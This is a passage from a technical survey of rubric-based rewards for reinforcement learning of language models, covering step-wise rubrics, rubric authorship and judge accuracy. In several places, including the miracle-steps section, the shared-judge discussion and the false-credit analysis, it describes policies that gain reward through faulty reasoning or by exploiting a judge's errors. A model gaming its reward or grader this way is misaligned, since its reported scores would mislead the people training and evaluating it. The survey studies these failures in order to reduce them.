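$$\hat A_{i,k}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends mostly on whether the final answer is right and slightly on format. In the second term, $d_{k,i}$ is the total rubric points the step earned or lost, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that total for step $k$ across the group. Suppose half the group answers correctly, so that a right answer has an advantage of 1. If one of its steps scores 1.5 standard deviations below average, the tokens in that step get an advantage of $1-1.5=-0.5$, so training makes them less likely while reinforcing the rest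 of the solution. The method compares steps by number, which is a weakness because step 2 of one solution may do something quite different from step 2 of another.

GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after solving each of 16,000 problems several times and comparing its correct solutions with its flawed ones. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, was the judge during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, all scored by matching the final answer. DAPO refines GRPO and, among other changes, replaces groups in which every response earned the same reward.

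| Training | 8B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Answer check, GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Answer check, DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Answer check plus step-wise rubric | 72.5 | 75.8 |

A single rubric score per response gained only 1.7 points over DAPO for the smaller policy and 0.8 for the larger one, while step-wise scores gained 5.3 and 3.5. Switching from GRPO to DAPO without a rubric gained 8.7 and 10.7 points, so comparing rubric training with plain GRPO could make the rubric seem more effective than it is.

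*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) proposes another way of combining factual criteria with criteria about the reasoning process. A response earns full reward if it meets every factual criterion, including the final answer and intermediate results. The process criteria count only if it fails that check, so the policy can reach a correct answer by a route the rubric doesn't describe. When Xie and colleagues reimplemented the method, it averaged 63.2 and 67.7 for the two policies, above plain GRPO but below DAPO.

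Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning in one solution to each of 30 competition problems. The policy trained with one rubric score per response reached a right answer with no faulty step in 10 of 29 usable solutions, and the policy trained with step-wise scores did so in 14 of 30. They didn't examine the policy trained with DAPO this way, so the results don't show whether either rubric made reasoning sounder than an answer check does. None of the step-wise policy's correctly answered solutions had a faulty step. The paper describes it as the only policy for which this was true, but its table shows the same for the untrained model, which answered only four problems correctly.

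Rewarding intermediate steps can add little when the basic reward already works. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) trained models on calculus problems that it had broken down into simpler ones. It added bonuses for naming the right rule, using the solutions of the simpler problems and getting intermediate derivations right. Together, they raised accuracy by 1.0 point over a reward for the answer and its format. The bonuses followed fixed rules, so the experiment didn't test a judge's verdicts.

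### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied faulty reasoning that passes an answer check. In one example, a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it simply produces the correct pair, checks it for $n=1$, and declares it the only solution. The researchers call such a jump a miracle step.

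Memory may explain many of these jumps. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the right one was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems on which it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces recall as well as derivation, because it can't distinguish them.

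Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a rubric. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria that targeted six kinds of faulty reasoning, then scored sample solutions against them from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores and used it as the judge. They then trained one 4-billion-parameter policy on the judge's scores and another on the answer check, using the same settings and the same set of about 9,000 problems.

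The paper reports how many AIME problems each policy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. When only solutions with valid reasoning counted, the rubric policy solved 62.6% and the answer-check policy 26.7%. When any correct answer counted, the rubric policy still led by about 84% to 58%, judging from the gaps the paper reports between the two measures. The gain therefore doesn't depend entirely on what the grader accepts as valid reasoning. But success in 1,024 attempts measures the range of problems a policy can ever solve, and a user usually gets one attempt.

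The rubric policy's correct answers contained 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for the other policy. Cases in which it ignored a condition, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Of the solutions to which the judge gave full marks, 17.6% had faulty reasoning.

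Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and judged which reasoning was valid in the test. In human checks, it agreed well with experts and didn't favour the rubric policy's solutions. But because Gemini also wrote the rubrics and supplied the training scores, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's mathematical ability. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that having Gemini score solutions directly would have been too expensive, at about 200 calls per problem to score every step. A cheaper control would have been to have Gemini score the sample solutions without the rubrics, since it had already scored them with the rubrics.

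### Finer rewards for a search query

With a reward of 0 or 1, a success rate of $p$ and $G$ independent responses, the chance that a group's rewards are all equal, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At $p=0.1$ and $G=8$ it is 43%. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at Vanguard, an investment company, proposed rubrics as a remedy in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had financial search in mind but tested the idea on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers.

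A 1.7-billion-parameter policy rewrote each question as a search query. Experts had graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as preserving the intent of the question and keeping the names in it. The same criteria applied to every prompt. The reward was

$$R=a\,R_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

where a program computed $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ from how high the passages containing the answer ranked, with deductions for queries that were badly formed or had lost key words. A judge scored the rubric. The table shows how often the top three passages included an answer, and what share of groups had any difference in reward for GRPO to learn from.

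| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded score and rubric, $a=0.85$ | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The hit-or-miss reward produced queries that worked less well than the original questions. The paper reports a gain of up to 6 points over that reward, but the graded retrieval score alone accounts for 4 of them and for nearly all of the increase in groups with a signal. The rubric added about 2 points at all three values of $a$ that the researchers tried. It therefore helped mainly by distinguishing good queries from bad ones, and only a little by making the reward "dense".

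Hard questions also contributed less to the problem than the paper's argument suggests. All eight queries failed in only 18% of groups. Since 93.5% of groups gave no signal, all eight must have succeeded in most of the others.

The gain carried over to a test that did not use the rubric. Another language model answered the questions from the retrieved passages, and two judges not used in training rated its answers. Adding the rubric to the reward raised their average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with better search, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

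### Scientific rubrics and multiple-choice tests

Better rubric scores are more persuasive if the policy also improves on tests that are less like its training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) looked for such transfer in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They had a large language model write questions based on a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and give each question a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the questions without seeing the source passages. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was given both the relevant passage and the rubric.

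On held-out questions, the model earned 26.1% of the available points before training and 71.7% after. The shared-judge objection is stronger here than for HealthBench because the same judge graded both training and test answers, and the same model wrote the rubrics for both. Bhattarai and colleagues accept that this result doesn't rule out the possibility that the policy learned to exploit the judge.

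They also ran four tests with fixed answers.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

None of these scores depends on the judge. The largest gains are in science, the subject of the training documents, but they start from suspiciously low scores. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing. It may have known more science than its score reflected, for instance if it often failed to state its choice in the expected form, and training could then have raised the score without improving its reasoning. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is also only 16 of 198 questions, from a single training run.

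No other policy in the experiment was trained on a holistic rating or a right-or-wrong reward, so the transfer may have little to do with rubrics in particular. Bhattarai and colleagues argue for rubrics on theoretical grounds, since averaging over many criteria reduces the judge's noise if its errors are independent. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that noise reduction isn't the main benefit, because their weighted sum averaged separate verdicts and still did worse than implicit aggregation.

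### Research plans judged by experts

Human experts can provide a test that doesn't depend on any model's judgments. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked machine-learning researchers to assess them. They used Llama-4-Maverick to process published papers, extracting a research goal and criteria for a good plan from each. For example, one criterion from a paper about improving the documentation of software tools was that the process must run without manual work. The training set for machine learning contained 6,872 goals with 10 criteria each.

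The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given only the goal. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, so the policy couldn't learn from a more capable judge, but it could still learn from the papers through the criteria. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any violations. The plan met the criterion only if there were none. In early runs, plans kept getting longer because longer plans covered more criteria, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

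Twenty-five experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model. They preferred it 77.1% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% for the soundness of its experiments, but only 43.7% for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility. The trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out. Goel and colleagues suspect that the judge was poor at recognising unnecessary cost, because it rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while a stronger model rated them as less efficient.

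This is good evidence that a rubric reward can improve work in ways that experts value. But the experts compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the result doesn't show that the rubric was necessary. A model trained on holistic ratings might have won as often.

Smaller experiments, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and Claude 4 Sonnet as grader, tested parts of the reward. The policy met 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full reward. Training on the general guidelines alone reached 20.9%, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that generic criteria aren't enough. But training on the specific criteria alone did no better, at 19.8%. The specific criteria list what a plan should contain, and the guidelines set how well it must deal with each item. The grader applied both, which favours the policy trained on both.

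### The size of the gains with and without a rubric in the test

The next table separates results on tests graded with a rubric from results on other tests. In each pair, the first score is from training with a rubric reward and the second is from the comparison method.

| Rival signal | Test graded with a rubric | Test without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rating | HealthBench: 35.9 and 23.9 (Gunjal and colleagues) | GPQA-Diamond: up to 7% higher (Gunjal and colleagues); IFEval: 64.7 and 64.6 (Weng and colleagues) |
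| Rating against a reference answer | HealthBench: 35.9 and 31.7 (Gunjal and colleagues) | GPQA-Diamond: a small lead (Gunjal and colleagues) |
| Answer check | – | Mathematics, 8B: 72.5 and 67.3; 32B: 75.8 and 72.3 (Xie and colleagues) |
| Graded retrieval score | – | Answer in top three: 74.0 and 71.9 (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | HealthBench: 35.9 and 20.4 (Gunjal and colleagues); scientific questions: 71.7 and 41.8 (Bhattarai and colleagues); research plans: 29.7 and 3.4 (Goel and colleagues) | – |

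Rubrics beat holistic ratings by a wide margin on HealthBench, but by little or nothing when a program does the grading. Some of that difference is expected, since a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a medical answer is more complete. But the clearest gains appear where the test most resembles the reward, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement a patient would notice. Developers with good reference answers have even less to gain from rubrics, because showing those answers to the judge already brings most of the benefit.

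The gains over programmed rewards are more reliable because they were measured by matching answers or finding the right passage. In mathematics, these gains also required a much stronger model to write the rubrics. A developer with such a model can therefore use it to improve on an answer check, but these results don't show whether a policy could gain as much from rubrics it wrote itself.

Rubric rewards show their largest gains over supervised fine-tuning, and all of those gains were measured on tests graded with a rubric. The fine-tuning examples were sometimes poor as well. The reference plans that Goel and colleagues used met only 24.1% of the criteria, because the model that summarised the papers had left out many details. Fine-tuning on these plans made the policy worse than before, as it copied their style and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. With better examples, fine-tuning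 can do better than rubric rewards, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where it beat every rubric reward on held-out physician criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues could have run their fine-tuned model on GPQA and the mathematics tests, but they compared it with the rubric-trained policy only on their own rubrics.

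## Experiments on how the rubric is written

Many of the gains over other rewards depended on a stronger model writing the rubrics. Researchers have tested how much a rubric's author and wording matter by training the same policy several times and changing only the rubric.

### Physicians, large models and small models

Physicians wrote a rubric for every HealthBench conversation, so Gunjal and colleagues could train one policy on the physicians' criteria and others on criteria that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the policy trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini wrote them from reference answers and 32.0% when it wrote them without reference answers.

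Physicians from the same project wrote the test's criteria, so the physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage. They didn't perform better, which suggests that a model can write the rubrics. But clinicians had vetted HealthBench's reference answers, so medical experts still supplied much of the content.

A difference of about one point means little here, because the paper gives o3-mini's rubrics with reference answers a score of 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up. The gap between the physicians' rubrics and the model's is smaller than that discrepancy. The 3.9-point gain from reference answers is more convincing.

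When the model writing the rubrics had no reference answer, GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, 34.2%, and those of five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Rubrics from one of the five, Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the policy, led to 31.9%, 8 points above the score for holistic ratings. Most of the rubrics' advantage over holistic ratings on this test therefore doesn't require a strong model to write them, although the judge was still GPT-4o-mini.

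People may nevertheless write stricter criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared model-written rubrics with a version that people had revised, and found that the revisions mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores from the revised rubrics by a weighted average of 0.115, about as much as five sets of GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from one another (0.120). The comparison covered scores for existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the stricter rubrics would train a better policy.

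### Importance labels and pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of o3-mini's rubrics and trained a new policy on what remained.

| Rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the labels changes the rewards only modestly. In the researchers' medical dataset, 31% of the criteria are essential. These carry 42% of the points under the numerical weights used for explicit aggregation, so equal weights would only reduce their share to 31%. Two responses change order only if one meets more of the important criteria and the other meets more of the minor ones. This can still matter for a particular prompt, as with the boric acid answer that names the wrong solvent, which would score higher than the shorter correct one under equal weights.

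Removing pitfalls may have made no difference because many of them repeated other criteria. The instructions for medical rubrics required every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, one criterion is explaining that a partial dose avoids complications from overcorrection, and the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. Gunjal and colleagues also suggest that a good pitfall has to anticipate the policy's mistakes, which is hard for a model writing from a reference answer.

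In another experiment, *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with and without pitfalls. The policy scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without. The researchers attribute the lower score to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria. Neither result shows that penalties are useless in general, since those of Baldo and colleagues did help. Their method added each penalty after finding the fault in the policy's own responses.

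### Checklists drawn from flawed answers

A rubric writer can anticipate mistakes more easily after seeing examples. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct saw only the instruction. In the candidate-based method, four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answered the instruction, and the 72B model then listed the ways such answers could fail.

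| Checklist | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| From the instruction alone | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| From flawed answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

On InFoBench, checklists drawn from flawed answers did as well as those drawn from the instruction alone. They did better on the other tests, and on IFEval the policy trained with instruction-only checklists scored slightly below the starting model. The researchers suggest that instruction-only checklists largely repeat the instruction, so they add little for a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

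Their ratings of the checklists only partly support this. The researchers rated 50 pairs by hand and scored the candidate-based checklists higher than the direct ones, both for testing one thing at a time (90 against 68) and for covering everything important (82 against 74). GPT-4o rated 500 pairs and also preferred the candidate-based checklists overall, but it rated the direct ones as more comprehensive.

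Criteria written for one prompt can also omit an obvious requirement. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. Goel and colleagues likewise got better research plans by combining specific criteria with general guidelines.

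### Contrasting a better answer with a worse one

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the model that wrote the rubric both responses from a preference pair and told it which one was preferred. The model wrote hard rules, which restate explicit requirements such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles, which describe qualities that could explain the preference, such as original expression. The same model then compared the two responses using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model chose the preferred response.

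They used the surviving rubrics to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric from a prompt alone and one to compare responses using it. The pair averaged 70.1% accuracy across ten preference tests, compared with 57.7% for the same model without fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changed both models, the result doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

The researchers then trained a policy by DPO, using the same starting model as the earlier checklist experiment and several of the same benchmarks. The new policy scored 47.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.2 for the checklist and 44.8 for the Skywork reward model. On IFEval it scored 79.5, slightly above the checklist policy's 78.6. So rubrics can do well on general requests too. However, these rubrics probably did well on AlpacaEval, a preference test, partly because the researchers had derived them from preferences.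 The OpenRubrics collection draws on preference data from Skywork's developers, and a Skywork reward model helped rank some of the responses.

A rubric writer that looks for differences between two responses can overlook essential points that both contain, as with ReVeR's. *QUBRIC* (2026) addresses this in its instructions to the rubric writer, which compares a stronger model's answer with the current policy's. The rubric writer has to create critical criteria for the content that both answers share as well as for what only the better answer contains.

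### Refining a rubric with two excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues instead contrast two excellent answers, since their theorem implies that errors among the best responses do the most damage in long training. Their method, refinement through differentiation, revises each rubric before training:

1. GPT-4.1 writes yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone and gives each a weight from 1 to 3.
2. Other models answer the prompt, which creates a pool of candidate answers.
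3. A judge scores the pool with the current rubric, and the two highest-scoring answers become the next pair.
4. GPT-4.1 compares these two answers and revises the rubric to separate them. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, the prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers diagnose a dangerous clot in the veins behind the eyes, and each earns 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric gives points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other nerves may be affected. Only one answer does either of these, so the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

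The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, the same base model after its developers' post-training.

| Training | Health: win rate | HealthBench score | Finance: win rate | General prompts: win rate |
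|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| One excellent pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 38.7% |
| Four excellent, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 39.7% |

In health, training on the initial rubrics gave a lower win rate than fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and lower than the 26.8% reached with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences. Refinement raised the win rate by 12.7 points. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics from a single pair soon peaked and then declined, while those trained on rubrics from several diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer.

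GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. The researchers used the same model for both to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the evaluator. The 5.1-point rise on HealthBench is better evidence that the answers improved, because physicians wrote those criteria. Even the best model trained on health lost to Qwen3-8B about two thirds of the time.

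The quality of the answers mattered, since one excellent pair did better than one good pair in every column. Diversity helped less consistently, adding 3.0 points in health but only 0.7 in finance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate scoring of the best responses. The rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong responses did rise from 40.3% to 49.2% with four excellent pairs, counting ties as errors. But it was only 47.9% with diverse pairs, and those rubrics trained better policies, so accuracy on strong responses can't fully explain the improvement.

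### Larger collections and harder criteria

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. A model first wrote criteria using a sample response and a set of principles for good rubrics. The researchers then merged criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reduce the effect of any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model examined two high-scoring responses and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. For code, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a criterion about handling edge cases efficiently.

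Adding these steps one at a time raised the trained policy's scores on two medical tests.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The increase from 75.6 to 79.5 on LLMEval-Med may not be strong support for harder criteria, because the paper's experiment on pitfalls reports 75.3 on the same benchmark for what seems to be the same final method. That score would eliminate the gain. The gain on HealthBench is only 1.2 points.

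Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts. The policy scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. This was the largest effect of any rubric change described here, but the new rubrics differed in several ways. Newer models wrote them, and RubricHub's medical rubrics average over 30 criteria, compared with 7.5 in the original dataset. On RubricHub's own prompts, the policy reached 60.9 with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a simple prompt, which suggests that using a newer model to write the rubrics accounts for much of the difference.

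The researchers also fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on selected responses and then ran reinforcement learning separately for each field. The version trained on medical prompts scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. The version trained on science prompts scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, far below GPT-5's 85.7.

### Searching before writing

All these rubric writers relied on what they already knew or on the answers they saw. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had the rubric writer search for information first. Over several rounds, it collected facts, requirements and common mistakes relevant to the prompt, then turned them into separate criteria of equal weight.

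The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,000 prompts, using rubrics from different sources. They also ran three rounds in which the policy researched and wrote a new set of rubrics for the same prompts, then trained on them. The table shows average scores on three tests of research with search tools and three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Multiple-choice tests |
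|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Criteria supplied with the training data | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

Rubrics the policy wrote itself gave the best multiple-choice results, so a stronger model isn't always needed to write them. But on research tasks, they added only 0.3 points in the first round and 1.0 by the third, while GPT-5's rubrics added 2.9. The comparison also varies who did the searching, but every condition included searching, so it can't show that searching improved the rubrics.

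GPT-5 wrote about 24 criteria per prompt, averaging fewer than five words each. The policy wrote about ten, which were at least three times as long. To test the effect of size, Mei and colleagues had the policy write rubrics of four sizes. The largest, with 40 to 50 criteria, gave the best average on research tasks (50.6), and the smallest, with 5 to 8, gave the best average on multiple-choice tests (72.8). Mei and colleagues describe the research scores as rising steadily with size, but the second-smallest rubrics gave only 45.4, lower than both the smallest rubrics and the starting model. A long list may help when an answer has to cover many points, but this experiment is weak evidence for any particular length.

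Performance collapsed when the policy wrote its own rubrics for too many rounds. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. Before the collapse, a growing share of rewards was near 0 or 1, and the researchers propose stopping when that share passes a threshold.

### What makes a criterion useful

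A useful criterion contains the fact it tests for. Zhang and colleagues tell their rubric writer to replace "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with a criterion that names Ottawa, so the judge doesn't need to know the answer already. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written criteria for a particular query identified the better of two answers more often than coarser human-written criteria did.

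The judge should also be able to check each criterion on its own. If one criterion asks for both George Washington's name and his number of terms, a response that gives only the name earns no more than one that gives neither. But splitting criteria too finely can let a policy collect points for isolated facts without giving a sound answer, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had a model rewrite 20 to 30 separate criteria as two to five broader requirements. The study's grouping experiment, which kept the original wording, suggests judging the criteria separately but rewarding related ones together.

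Finally, some of the policy's current responses should meet the criterion and others should fail it. In a group of 16 responses, the chance that all get the same verdict is almost zero if each has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, but 44% if each has a 95% chance and 85% if each has a 99% chance. Zhang and colleagues' advice that a model should fail about half the criteria therefore makes sense for training, as long as that model is the policy. Shan and Shao suggest using held-out preference data to measure how well a rubric discriminates between responses, but a rubric could pass that test and still give every response from the current policy the same score.

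As the policy improves, it will meet some criteria nearly every time, and those criteria will stop affecting the updates. A criterion that requires an essential safety warning should stay in the rubric even then. If some responses begin to omit the warning, the criterion will lower their reward and so affect the updates again. Without the criterion, the policy could drop the warning without losing reward.

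## Tests of how accurately judges apply a rubric

A well-written criterion helps training only if the judge applies it correctly. To test a judge, researchers have it mark a fixed set of responses, then compare its verdicts with those of stronger models or human experts. These tests measure how often the judge makes mistakes on ordinary responses. During training, the policy can learn to write responses that trigger those mistakes, so the judge's accuracy may fall.

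### Agreement with stronger models

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A 7-billion-parameter policy, not yet trained on rubrics, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The panel and the judges then marked the answers against the same rubrics. In the table, false credit is the percentage of all verdicts in which a judge marked a criterion as met but most of the panel did not. Missed credit is the percentage of all verdicts in which most of the panel marked a criterion as met but the judge did not.

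| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False credit: medicine | False credit: science | Missed credit: medicine | Missed credit: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
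| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiments. Its verdicts differed from the panel's about a sixth of the time in medicine and about a quarter of the time in science.

Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were marking unmet criteria as met. In a sample of the medical prompts, the policy met only about 30% of the criteria by weight, so a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would agree with the panel roughly 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B's 62% in medicine. Assuming that 30% rate, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit for about half of the unmet criteria, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for GPT-OSS-120B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B and agreed with the panel on 90% of verdicts.

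### Why false credit does more harm than missed credit

Suppose a rubric for the question about a feverish infant requires the response to give a temperature at which to seek care. At first, 20% of the policy's responses give one, 10% only say to call a doctor if the fever is high, and 70% don't mention the subject. A lenient judge credits the vague responses as well as the specific ones. A strict judge credits only half of the specific ones, because it recognises temperatures in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Each judge misgrades 10% of the responses.

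Heavy training on this criterion alone would leave only the responses that earn credit, in the same proportions to one another as before. Under the lenient judge, a third of the policy's responses would be vague, so the judge's error rate would rise from 10% to 33%. Under the strict judge, every response would give a temperature in Celsius, and the judge would make no errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that a scoring error only adds noise when a judge marks finished work, but a systematic error becomes an incentive during training.

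Missed credit can still harm training. If the judge never recognizes that a criterion has been met, the policy gets no reward for meeting it. When a criterion describes a fault, a judge that misses the fault gives the response too much reward instead of too little.

### Agreement with human experts

The panel can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They reported macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. For each type of verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right) and recall (the share of criteria deserving that verdict that receive it). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If responses met 77% of the criteria, a judge that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would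 be only 44 out of 100.

The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so this comparison gives no evidence that the panel is more accurate. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, which may partly reflect mistakes the three models share. The expert comparison used different prompts, rubrics and responses, so its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

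Experts also disagree with one another. On HealthBench, physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time, and with the GPT-4.1 grader about as often. The grader's macro-F1 was 70.9. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts and found that the physicians who marked a case did not all agree in 22.5% of cases. These verdicts cover only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, so they don't show how well the grader applies a criterion written for a single conversation.

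The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split over borderline ones. Few were consistently stricter than others, and the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since missing context explained about 3% of its variation.

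Results in law and finance are similar. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts mark answers to 101 tasks. The experts scored 81.3 for agreement with each other. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored 80.2 and 80.1 for agreement with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76.5. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test on financial reports, models agreed with experts on 84.8% of verdicts, while experts agreed with each other on 81.1%.

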